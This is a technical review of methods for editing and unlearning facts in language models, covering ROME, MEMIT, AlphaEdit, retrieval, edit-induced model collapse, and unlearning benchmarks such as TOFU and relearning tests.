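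Ye and colleagues explain this by pointing out that an edit sets the model's answer to only one prompt. Countless models would give that answer but differ on everything else. One has learned that Marrant was born in Ghent, while another has learned only to say "Ghent" after her name. The editing loss doesn't distinguish between them, so minor details of the method determine which one results. In their tests, lowering the learning rate in MEMIT's search for new values did more to prevent such mistakes than a method designed for the purpose.

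In a chat, the model can also write first that Marrant was born in Ghent and then answer the next step from what it already knows about Ghent, so the edit has to work only once, on roughly the question it was made for. The ROME-edited Qwen model worked step by step in 81.3% of its correct answers. Most answers also got either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%), as one would expect if the model either recalled the new fact at the first step or didn't.

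This doesn't fully reconcile the two sets of results. Gao and colleagues also let their models reason before answering, and ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did especially badly in that setting. Their study used a larger model and a different dataset, and it wrote all the facts into the same model, which is a harsh test for ROME in particular. A sensible next test would keep the chat format and the questions fixed and vary only the number of edits. So far, the better scores show that a model can reason with an edited fact, but not that it will do so after thousands of corrections.

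### When nothing settles what else should change

The table of Marrant's facts left out the hard cases. For example, if the model's answers also place her at a Brussels school, it is unclear whether those should change too. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* that it is often undefined what else should change when one fact does.

Probability theory offers an answer in principle. Someone who learns that Marrant was born in Ghent should revise every other belief $c$ to

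$$P(c \mid \text{Ghent}) = \frac{P(c \text{ and Ghent})}{P(\text{Ghent})}$$

This requires probabilities for combinations of facts, and an edit doesn't provide them. Suppose two people both think there is a 92% chance she was born in Brussels and an 8% chance she was born in Ghent (hypothetical numbers), but they have different beliefs about her school.

| Birthplace and school | First person | Second person |
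|---|---|---|
| Brussels, Brussels | 90% | 91% |
| Brussels, Ghent | 2% | 1% |
| Ghent, Brussels | 3% | 7% |
| Ghent, Ghent | 5% | 1% |

After learning the true birthplace, the first person should think it only 37.5% likely (3 divided by 8) that she went to school in Brussels, and the second should think it 87.5% likely. The second may have seen the school's records, while the first only assumed that she grew up where she was born. Both are reasoning correctly, even though the same correction has different consequences for each.

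When an edit is false, it is even less clear which connected facts should change. An edit that puts the Space Needle in Paris doesn't specify whether it was moved there or built there, so it leaves open whether Seattle ever had one. Datasets such as RippleEdits and MQuAKE mostly avoid this difficulty by testing consequences that follow from the new fact and other fixed facts, such as the region a city belongs to. Their scores are therefore little evidence of whether edits reach more loosely connected facts, as most facts in a person's life are.

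Correcting a real error is easier in one respect, because an evaluator can look up the right answers, such as which school Marrant went to. But the model can't work out the school from her birthplace, so it would be unfair to count its old answer about the school as a failure of the edit. If that answer is also wrong, the developer has to correct it separately.

### Editing compared with retrieval

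A developer could also leave the weights alone and look up the right fact for each question. This method, called retrieval, extends in-context editing to a large store of facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) used real updates to compare retrieval with editing and continued fine-tuning.

Their dataset, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 questions about facts that people changed or added in Wikidata between February and July 2024. It is many times larger than the usual editing datasets and is split into eight successive batches. The models they studied failed 82% of the questions. Further questions reword each fact, ask about it in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective, check a similar fact that should stay the same, or combine two updates. An example of combining updates is that podcasts are named after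 the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, so a model should be able to say who makes the product that podcasts are named after.

Editing methods performed poorly with updates on this scale. Thede and colleagues found that retrieval could do better, even on the measures that editing researchers use, and so could continued fine-tuning combined with model merging, which blends the weights of different versions of a model. This agrees with HalluEditBench, where putting a fact in the prompt generalised better than any edit to the weights, and with the later success of breadth-first fine-tuning on 3,000 facts from WikiBigEdit. But the updates include newly added facts as well as changed ones, so many of the 82% are probably gaps in the models' knowledge rather than errors they had learned.

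Retrieval adds computation to every question, and multi-step questions are difficult because the system may need to find several facts before it is clear which ones matter. Like an external memory, retrieval only masks the old answer, which returns if the search misses the entry on Marrant. HalluEditBench suggests that a user who insists on Brussels may be able to get the model to abandon a correction even when the prompt contains it.

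## What editing damages

Retrieval leaves the weights alone, so the model's other answers stay as they were. An edit changes a matrix that the model also uses for many other facts and for tasks that have little to do with facts. If another subject's key points partly in the same direction as the edited subject's key, the edit changes the other subject's output too, as happened to Marrant's colleague in the two-dimensional example. An edit can also make the model give the new answer to any question about the edited subject, and a long series of edits can enlarge the values in the matrix until they outweigh the rest of the model.

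### The new answer in the wrong place

*REACT* (2025) gives the example of an edit that moves Luka Doncic from the Mavericks to the Lakers. After the edit, a model asked who he plays with may answer "Lakers" instead of naming a teammate. The editing loss does little to prevent this because it mainly sets the answer to one prompt.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured how likely an edited model is to give the new answer to questions where it cannot be right. They edited GPT-J with false facts, such as Steve Jobs founding Microsoft. One type of question then asked about a connected fact, such as which college Microsoft's founder attended. On these questions, the unedited model gave the new answer an average probability of 0.27%, and the model edited with ROME gave it 41%. Some of an edited model's failures on connected facts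 therefore happen because it repeats the new answer instead of giving the right one.

The table shows how often the right answer was more probable than the new one.

| Method | Multi-step questions | Other facts about the subject ("When was Microsoft founded?") | Same question about another subject ("Who founded Amazon?") |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94.2% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| ROME | 34.9% | 6.8% | 79.6% |
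| MEMIT | 50.5% | 17.7% | 82.1% |
| MEND | 84.4% | 33.8% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 25.6% | 61.5% | 9.7% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 85.8% | 77.1% | 80.2% |

ROME and MEMIT appear almost harmless on the usual locality test for CounterFact (last column) but do great damage on the test in the column before it, as expected when keys identify only the subject. Fine-tuning mostly shows the reverse pattern. Its 61.5% overstates how much it preserved, because the right answers had an average probability of only 0.4%. In most of those cases, the fine-tuned model assigned a low probability to both answers. The limited version of fine-tuning did little harm, but its edits carried over to only 45% of rewordings.

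Adding more rewordings of the new fact to a MEMIT edit made misplaced answers of every kind more common, while adding true statements about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, made them rarer. A developer who corrects Marrant's birthplace should therefore include her profession and employer in the edit, not just rewordings of the fact that she was born in Ghent. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also tried making the edited model imitate the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. For ROME, this raised the score on other facts about the subject from 6.8% to 28.4%, still far below the original 80.4%.

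Edited models are also much too confident in the new answer. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that unedited models recall a fact with an average probability of 39–52%. After edits with a batched version of ROME, the average for edited facts was 92–99%. They suggest early stopping, which ends the search for a new value as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in every context used for the search. With AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B, this lowered the average probability from 75% to 33%. It also helped the model keep its edits. After 10,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 88.4% of cases, compared with 72.7% without early stopping.

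### Weights that grow with every edit

A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so a layer with larger outputs has more influence on the final answer. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that long series of edits increase the edited layers' influence in this way. On Llama3-8B, the size of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) grew to more than ten times the original with MEMIT and twice the original with AlphaEdit.

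Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edited layer supports Ghent with a strength of 1 and the other layers support Brussels with a strength of 3, so the model answers Brussels. If the edited layer's outputs become five times as large, its support for Ghent rises to 5 and the model answers Ghent. This would mask the old answer without overwriting it, because the other layers still support Brussels as much as before. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues explain the loss of general ability in the same way, since the larger outputs also distort answers to questions that depended on the other layers.

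Editing enlarges some entries of a matrix much more than others. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J increased the size of one matrix about 200-fold, from 106 to 20,947, but the sum of the absolute values of its entries grew less than sixfold, so a small fraction of the entries must have become enormous.

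### Single edits that ruin a model

Some edits ruin a model immediately. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model could no longer write coherent text. The new fact was true, so the damage isn't limited to edits that insert false facts.

To look for other cases, they needed a quick test to run after each of many thousands of edits. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

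$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Yang, Sun and colleagues counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. They made each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b, fewer than one edit in 250 for each model. MEND, MEMIT and fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes caused none in the same test.

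The table shows the worst case for each model. PIQA tests physical common sense with two options per question. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA it predicts a passage's last word.

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% |
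| Llama2-7b | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

All three models ended up close to random guessing.

The same group found the cause in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). ROME's formula divides the update by a number that depends on the subject's key. The formula calls for the key averaged over random passages throughout. The published code used that average, $\bar{k}$, in one place and the key for the name alone, $k^u$, in another, so it divided by

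$$(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top k^u$$

When the two keys are similar, this does no harm. In GPT-J, the divisor averaged 12.78 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that caused a collapse. Dividing by 0.04 instead of 12.78 makes an update about 320 times as large.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the keys differed when the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by". The first token has no text before it, and its internal vectors are very unlike those of later tokens. When a random passage precedes the name, the name's key looks normal. A special token before every input protects Llama2-7b, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b, which collapsed in the same way when the researchers removed it. Llama2-7b's own 21 cases had subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

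Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapses. GPT-J's highest perplexity on the dangerous edits fell from 25,909 to 51.8, close to the original 49.0. But the edits then usually failed, with success rates between 5% and 31%, because the test prompts began with the subject, which produced the unusual key. Putting a random passage before each test prompt raised success to 91–100%, but only to 17–33% on reworded prompts. In a chat, other text normally comes before the subject's name, so needing the extra passage may matter less than these tests suggest.

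*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also describes the sudden collapses and provides a new version of the code. Most of the single-edit collapses therefore came from a fault in one program, rather than from a general danger in changing one fact.

### Gradual and then sudden forgetting

The same fault helps to explain an earlier result. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* used ROME to make up to 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one after another. Nearly all new edits succeeded until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample. The model then lost almost all its earlier edits, and new edits soon stopped working. It could also no longer do four tasks it had done before: judging whether a film review was positive, recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, and spotting ungrammatical sentences.

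When the researchers applied the edit that had broken the model to a fresh copy, that copy broke too. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The timing of the collapse also fits the count by Yang, Sun and colleagues. If 85 of CounterFact's 21,919 edits make GPT-J collapse, the first of these should come after about 260 edits on average in a random series, and 98% of series of 1,000 edits should contain at least one.

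The slower damage has a different cause and began well before the breaking point. GPT-J was already forgetting earlier edits, giving more wrong answers about neighbouring subjects and doing gradually worse on the four tasks. No two edits concerned the same subject, so it forgot earlier edits because edits to different facts interfered with one another. MEMIT also had a breaking point, after about 1,400 edits, but the edit responsible did no such damage to a fresh copy of the model, so the collapse came from the accumulation of edits. Until then, GPT-J forgot about a third as many edits with MEMIT as with ROME and kept its scores on the four tasks, although the smaller GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases much earlier.

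The same study tested fine-tuning one layer with a limit on weight changes. The model never reached a breaking point, but it forgot earlier edits so fast that it retained only a handful at a time. Yang, Sun and colleagues found fine-tuning more destructive than ROME on ordinary facts. After 107 edits to Llama2-7b, chosen to exclude dangerous ones, the model's LAMBADA score fell from 68.1% to 0.02% with fine-tuning and to 67.3% with ROME.

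Both studies used depth-first training, which never returns to earlier facts. Jeong and colleagues compared editors with LocFT-BF, a breadth-first method. For Llama3-8B after 3,000 edits, the table gives the average score on five general tests and locality, which here means agreement with the original model's predictions on unrelated prompts.

| Method | CounterFact locality | CounterFact general score | ZsRE locality | ZsRE general score |
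|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 62.1 | 100% | 62.1 |
| ROME | 1.0% | 17.5 | 0.3% | 17.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8% | 25.5 | 36.1% | 35.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 1.9% | 41.9 | 51.2% | 62.1 |

Fine-tuning preserved general ability better than either editor on both datasets, and on ZsRE it also preserved unrelated answers better. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit changed fewer unrelated answers than fine-tuning did, but still changed most of them. UltraEdit, a newer editor, kept the general score at about 61 on both datasets, but succeeded on only 35.9% of the CounterFact edits.

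### Collapse as damage to a few directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues offer the most detailed recent account of collapse by accumulation. They split a weight matrix into simple parts with singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along one direction, $v_i$, and adds a proportional amount of the output direction $u_i$, scaled by the part's strength, $\sigma_i$. In Llama3-8B, keeping only the strongest parts, up to 5% of the total strength, preserved 62.6% of the model's performance on four language tasks. Random changes of a fixed size sharply reduced performance when they affected the strongest directions, but had almost no effect when they affected the weakest.

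The researchers then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general abilities both held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated rapidly, and almost nothing was left of either after the twentieth. The strongest directions gradually rotated and ended nearly at right angles to where they had started.

This alone doesn't show that the rotation caused the collapse. The overall similarity between the strong parts before and after editing fell sharply only after about round 15, when the model's performance was already declining. A better test is to protect those directions and see whether the collapse still happens. The researchers' method, REVIVE, does this by removing from every update any component that involves one of the $k$ strongest input or output directions:

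$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>k}\sum_{j>k} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the amount by which the original update links input direction $v_j$ to output direction $u_i$. REVIVE can be added to existing editors. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, the results were as follows. NSE is an editor designed for long series.

| Method | New answer beats old | New answer beats old on rewordings | Neighbours keep the true answer |
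|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.0% | 9.4% | 89.7% |
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 55.0% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% |
| NSE | 77.6% | 44.4% | 86.1% |
| NSE with REVIVE | 98.9% | 92.3% | 65.7% |

Models kept much more of their general ability when REVIVE protected their strongest directions. Without it, scores on the language tasks fell to almost zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and collapsed after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. With it, models kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000 edits. This is good evidence that damage to the strongest directions contributes to collapse.

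These results are weaker evidence that thousands of edits are safe. The last column compares only two answers, so a model that ranked them at random would score about 50%. With REVIVE, MEMIT's score is closer to 50% than to the unedited model's 89.7%. Adding REVIVE to NSE lowered the score by 20 points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that NSE alone scored well because its edits often failed, but more than three-quarters of them succeeded on this measure. Protecting the strongest directions seems to preserve abilities that the whole matrix supports, such as understanding sentences, better than it preserves individual facts.

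The researchers also made 20,000 CounterFact edits and 19,086 ZsRE edits to Llama3-8B, and report that REVIVE still greatly improved the editing methods it was added to. Their other models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, are older and smaller. The general tests were short classification tasks.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues claim that their method, ENCORE, can make 10,000 edits without loss of general performance. It combines early stopping with a penalty on the growth of the weights. They tested GPT-2 XL, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on six tasks, including MMLU and judgements of sentiment and grammar. The number of edits a method can make before general performance falls depends heavily on the test. AlphaEdit preserved general performance for 8,000 edits by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' measure, but caused severe losses after 3,000 on Jeong and colleagues' general tests, which include mathematics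 and translation.

### Damage that locality tests miss

An edit can pass a locality test and still ruin the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It got a perfect locality score, but the model's perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and its PIQA score fell to 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity unchanged. A locality test contains only a few questions about each edit, and completing a short phrase requires few of a model's abilities.

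*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds three faults in how the usual tests are scored.

Many tests for editing damage compare the edited model's answers with an answer key instead of with the original model's answers. Before editing, Llama3-8B agreed with the key on only 33% of a sample of ZsRE locality questions, which ask about facts the edit shouldn't change. On the rest, the test can't show whether an edit damaged the model's knowledge, because the model didn't have that knowledge before the edit.

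Teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct preceding tokens, inflates locality scores too. With it, Llama3-8B predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly on questions it had got wrong.

Finally, each question counts only as passed or failed. CounterFact's locality test compares the probabilities of only two answers, so it doesn't detect when a third becomes more probable than both. Its test of edit success has the same limitation.

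Liu, Xu and colleagues instead compare the model's predictions before and after editing. One of their measures is how often the most likely first token of the answer stays the same. The table shows results on unrelated ZsRE questions after a single batch of 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. AdaEdit is another locate-then-edit method.

| Method | Standard locality score | Same most likely first token |
|---|---|---|
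| No edit | 38.6% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 13.8% |

By the standard score, all three editors improved the model's answers to questions they were supposed to leave alone. AdaEdit scored best of the ten methods tested, although it changed the most likely first token on 86% of the questions.

The standard scores also barely change when an editing method protects old knowledge less. Reducing the weight that MEMIT gives to existing keys by a factor of 10,000 lowered CounterFact's locality score only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but it lowered agreement on the first token from 95.4% to 74.1%.

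However, a changed first token can reflect a change in style rather than damage. The original model might begin "The actor who played him was", and the edited one with the actor's name. Training on 2,000 short answers could well cause this change, which would also explain why the standard scores rose. The new measure therefore probably overstates the harm on ZsRE, while the old one can miss it completely. To distinguish damage from a change in style, a researcher could let both versions of the model write complete answers and check whether the facts in them still agree.

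## Unlearning: removing an answer without replacing it

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model without supplying a replacement. Most edits and corrections instead raise the probability of a new answer, without controlling what happens to the old one. Researchers developed unlearning mainly to remove private or hazardous information, so the answers it targets are nearly always correct. The results still matter for correcting errors because they show whether further training can remove an answer from the weights at all.

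The training data is divided into the forget set, $S_F$, which contains the examples to be removed, and the retain set, $S_R$, which contains the rest. Unlearning is usually considered successful if the model behaves like one trained on $S_R$ alone. Retraining a large model from scratch on $S_R$ would meet this standard, but it takes far too much compute to repeat for every request.

### Two hundred invented authors

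In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test small enough to make that comparison. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, covering details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. They then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

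Because the authors are invented, the models could have learned about them only through fine-tuning. The researchers could therefore produce the ideal result with little computation, by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the other authors only. They call this copy the retain model.

### Raising the loss

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step. Each step makes the stored answer $a$ to a question $q$ less probable:

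$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid q)$$

Used alone, this also damages the model's other answers. Gradient difference therefore adds the ordinary loss on the retain set. With $L(S)$ for the average loss on a set of examples, it minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F) + L(S_R)$$

A third version replaces the second term with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on the retain set, much like self-distillation.

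All three versions have the same weakness. In ordinary training, the push on an answer's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the answer's current probability, so the push shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of this push but keeps its size, so it pushes harder as the answer becomes less likely, and its loss has no minimum at which to stop.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a remedy known as NPO. It adapts direct preference optimisation by keeping only the rejected response from each pair, which here is the answer to forget. With $r = P_\theta(a \mid q)/P_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)$, the answer's probability relative to its value before unlearning, the loss is

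$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{S_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This can't fall below zero, which is why *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes the method as more stable. Differentiating the loss gives gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{S_F}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

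The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the weight stays near 1. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO then turns back into gradient ascent. Suppose Model C gives Brussels as Ilse Marrant's birthplace with 97% probability, and a developer wants it to forget that answer. If each city is a single choice and $\beta$ is 1, the downward push on the score for Brussels changes as follows.

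| Probability of "Brussels" | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The gentler push has a cost. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

Neither loss specifies what the model should answer instead. As Brussels loses probability, the other cities gain it, and the most probable ones gain most. Model B, which answers Brussels six times in ten and Ghent three, would probably switch to Ghent, so unlearning alone could correct an error when the right answer is latent. Model C gives Ghent almost no probability, so it would probably switch to another wrong city. These are only predictions from the formulas, because experiments on unlearning start from right answers.

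### Training towards "I don't know"

Another method does give the model something to say. For every question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues replaced the answer with one of 100 phrases such as "I'm not sure". With $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ for the altered set, the loss is

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(S_R) + L(S_F^{\text{idk}})$$

They call this preference optimisation, although the loss is that of ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried direct preference optimisation and found it unstable.

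Unlearning teaches a model to decline questions it gets right, using the same target responses that refusal data uses for questions it gets wrong.

| Question | Target in refusal data | Target in unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets it wrong | "I don't know" | Usually not in the data |
| The model gets it right, and should keep the answer | The answer | The answer |
| The model gets it right, and should forget the answer | The answer | "I don't know" |

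This makes it harder to train the model to refuse selectively. When a model is trained on refusal data, its refusals can depend on internal differences between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. The model learned all the fictitious authors in TOFU from the same kind of text in the same training run, so it has no such difference to use and must learn which names to refuse questions about.

A held falsehood belongs in the first row of the table, since the model gets the question wrong and refusal data would include it. But the model gives its false answer as steadily as it gives a fact, so the falsehood behaves more like the last row. Teaching Model C to say "I don't know" about Marrant's birthplace is therefore unlearning in practice. Cheang and colleagues' results on errors of association suggest that this is hard.

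### Disrupting internal representations

The methods so far act on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on its activations at chosen layers. Let $h(x)$ be the current activations for a text $x$, $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ those of the original model, and $u$ a vector pointing in a random direction. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in S_F}\,\lVert h(x) - u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in S_R}\,\lVert h(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2$$

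The first term scrambles what later layers receive when the text concerns the forbidden subject, and the second keeps the rest unchanged. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two. The later layers can then no longer read the answer, but the loss doesn't require removing it from the earlier layers.

### How TOFU measures forgetting

A model may stop giving an answer and still rate it above the alternatives. To detect this, Maini and colleagues compare the probability of a reworded true answer, $\tilde{a}$, with the average probability of five false ones, $\hat{a}_1$ to $\hat{a}_5$, adjusting each for its length in tokens:

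$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. If a model gives that genre an adjusted probability of 0.8 and the false genres an average of 0.4, its truth ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A model that was never trained on facts about her should have a ratio nearer 1. If a model answers "I don't know" but its ratio stays at 0.5, training has hidden the answer without removing it.

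The researchers compute this ratio for every question in the forget set, once for the unlearned model and once for the retain model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the unlearned model from one that was never trained on data about the authors.

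This test is stricter when the forget set is larger. With two forgotten authors (40 questions), the gap must reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors (400 questions), about 10 points is enough. The test is therefore easiest to pass with the smallest forget set, but gradient ascent, gradient difference, the version with a penalty on changed predictions, and "I don't know" training all failed even then. Llama-2-7B never scored above 0.01, and doubling the length of training did not help Phi-1.5.

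On larger forget sets, some models did reach high forget quality, but they were no longer usable. After two epochs of unlearning, one model wrote of an author's plans, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..." A model that writes nonsense gives true and false answers similarly low probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never learned the facts.

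For this reason TOFU has a second score, model utility. It combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, overlap with its wording, and the truth ratio) on three sets of questions: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one bad result lowers it sharply. If eight results are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is 0.30.

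Later methods did much better on these scores. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest forget set. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that replacing the gradient-ascent term in gradient difference preserved most of the model's utility. The first methods' failure on TOFU therefore doesn't show that the test is impossible to pass.

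### What else the model loses

Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge that resembles what it removes. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget ten invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors became much worse, even though the loss included a term to protect them. Its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its answers about the world hardly changed. The term gave limited protection because the researchers used only one retained example for each forgotten one, to keep the computation in proportion to the size of the request.

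We would expect this ordering from the overlap between keys. It therefore makes sense to fill the retain set with close neighbours of the forgotten fact, such as the birthplaces of other engineers if the fact is Marrant's birthplace. Maini and colleagues expect that a suitable retain set will be hard to find outside a test that provides one.

Unlearning towards "I don't know" might also make a model less willing to answer in general. TOFU doesn't count refusals separately, and they lower its utility score in the same way as wrong answers, so it can't show how large this effect is. The best available guide is the over-refusal that ordinary refusal training causes. Over-refusal could be worse after unlearning, because the questions to refuse are more similar to the questions to answer.

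With both gradient difference and "I don't know" training on TOFU, the model's utility first dropped steeply while forget quality rose, then recovered while forget quality declined. Maini and colleagues attributed this to an unstable balance between the two parts of the loss. Another possibility is that training on the retained authors also brought back answers about the forgotten ones.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

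A relearning test retrains an unlearned model on part of what it lost and checks whether the rest comes back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed the most careful version. One of their datasets contains harmless facts about the dates of twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos becoming King of Spain in 1975 and Pac-Man being released in 1980.

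The test has four steps:

1. Divide the facts at random into five groups of 157.
2. Make the model unlearn all five groups, using plain statements of the facts.
3. Retrain it on four of the groups (628 facts), now as multiple-choice questions with the right answers.
4. Test it on the fifth group, which the retraining left out.

Retraining on the other 628 answers gives the model no information about the held-out facts, so it could not restore them if unlearning had removed them. But if unlearning had only taught the model not to give such answers, the retraining might undo that habit for all of them, including the held-out ones.

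This reasoning depends on the facts being independent of one another. Suppose the retraining set included the date of Franco's death and the held-out set included the date of Juan Carlos's accession two days later. The model could work out the second from the first, and the test would count a newly learned answer as a recovered one. Earlier relearning tests either retrained on very few facts to avoid such leaks or used more facts and risked leaks. Deeb and Roger used independent facts, so they could retrain at length.

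They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts, after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts, after retraining}}$$

Giving both models the same retraining cancels out whatever the model gains from practice with the question format.

They tested Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on every wrong option for each question. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Recovery rates were above 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training. Results were similar for questions on hazardous subjects.

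Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so the recovery rate would be above zero even if none of the facts remained. If the original model scored 80%, guessing would give a recovery rate of 31%, and a rate of 88% would be about 83% of the way from guessing to full recovery. Multiple choice also tests whether a model can pick out the right year, which is easier than producing it unprompted. Even allowing for both effects, most of the facts were still in the weights.

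The dates still came back when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge therefore can't explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

Of the three methods, training on wrong options is the closest to a correction, because it teaches new answers. It lowered accuracy less than the other two, and the old answers returned after retraining. But it taught three incompatible answers to each question instead of a single replacement. The recovered answers were also again true, and retraining on 628 true dates may encourage a model to give true dates in general.

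The same design could test a correction. A researcher would collect several hundred independent falsehoods that a model holds, correct them all, retrain the model on its old wrong answers to four-fifths of the questions, and then ask it the remaining fifth. Retraining on errors might make the model answer wrongly in general, so the researcher should count how often it returns to its own old error rather than giving another wrong answer. If Model C went back to Brussels, and not to Lyon, the correction had only masked the falsehood.

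### Facts learned during fine-tuning

One dataset gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then made it unlearn them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Since the original model can't score above 100%, their unlearned models got fewer than 35% of the held-out birthdays right. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so almost none of the unlearned information had come back.

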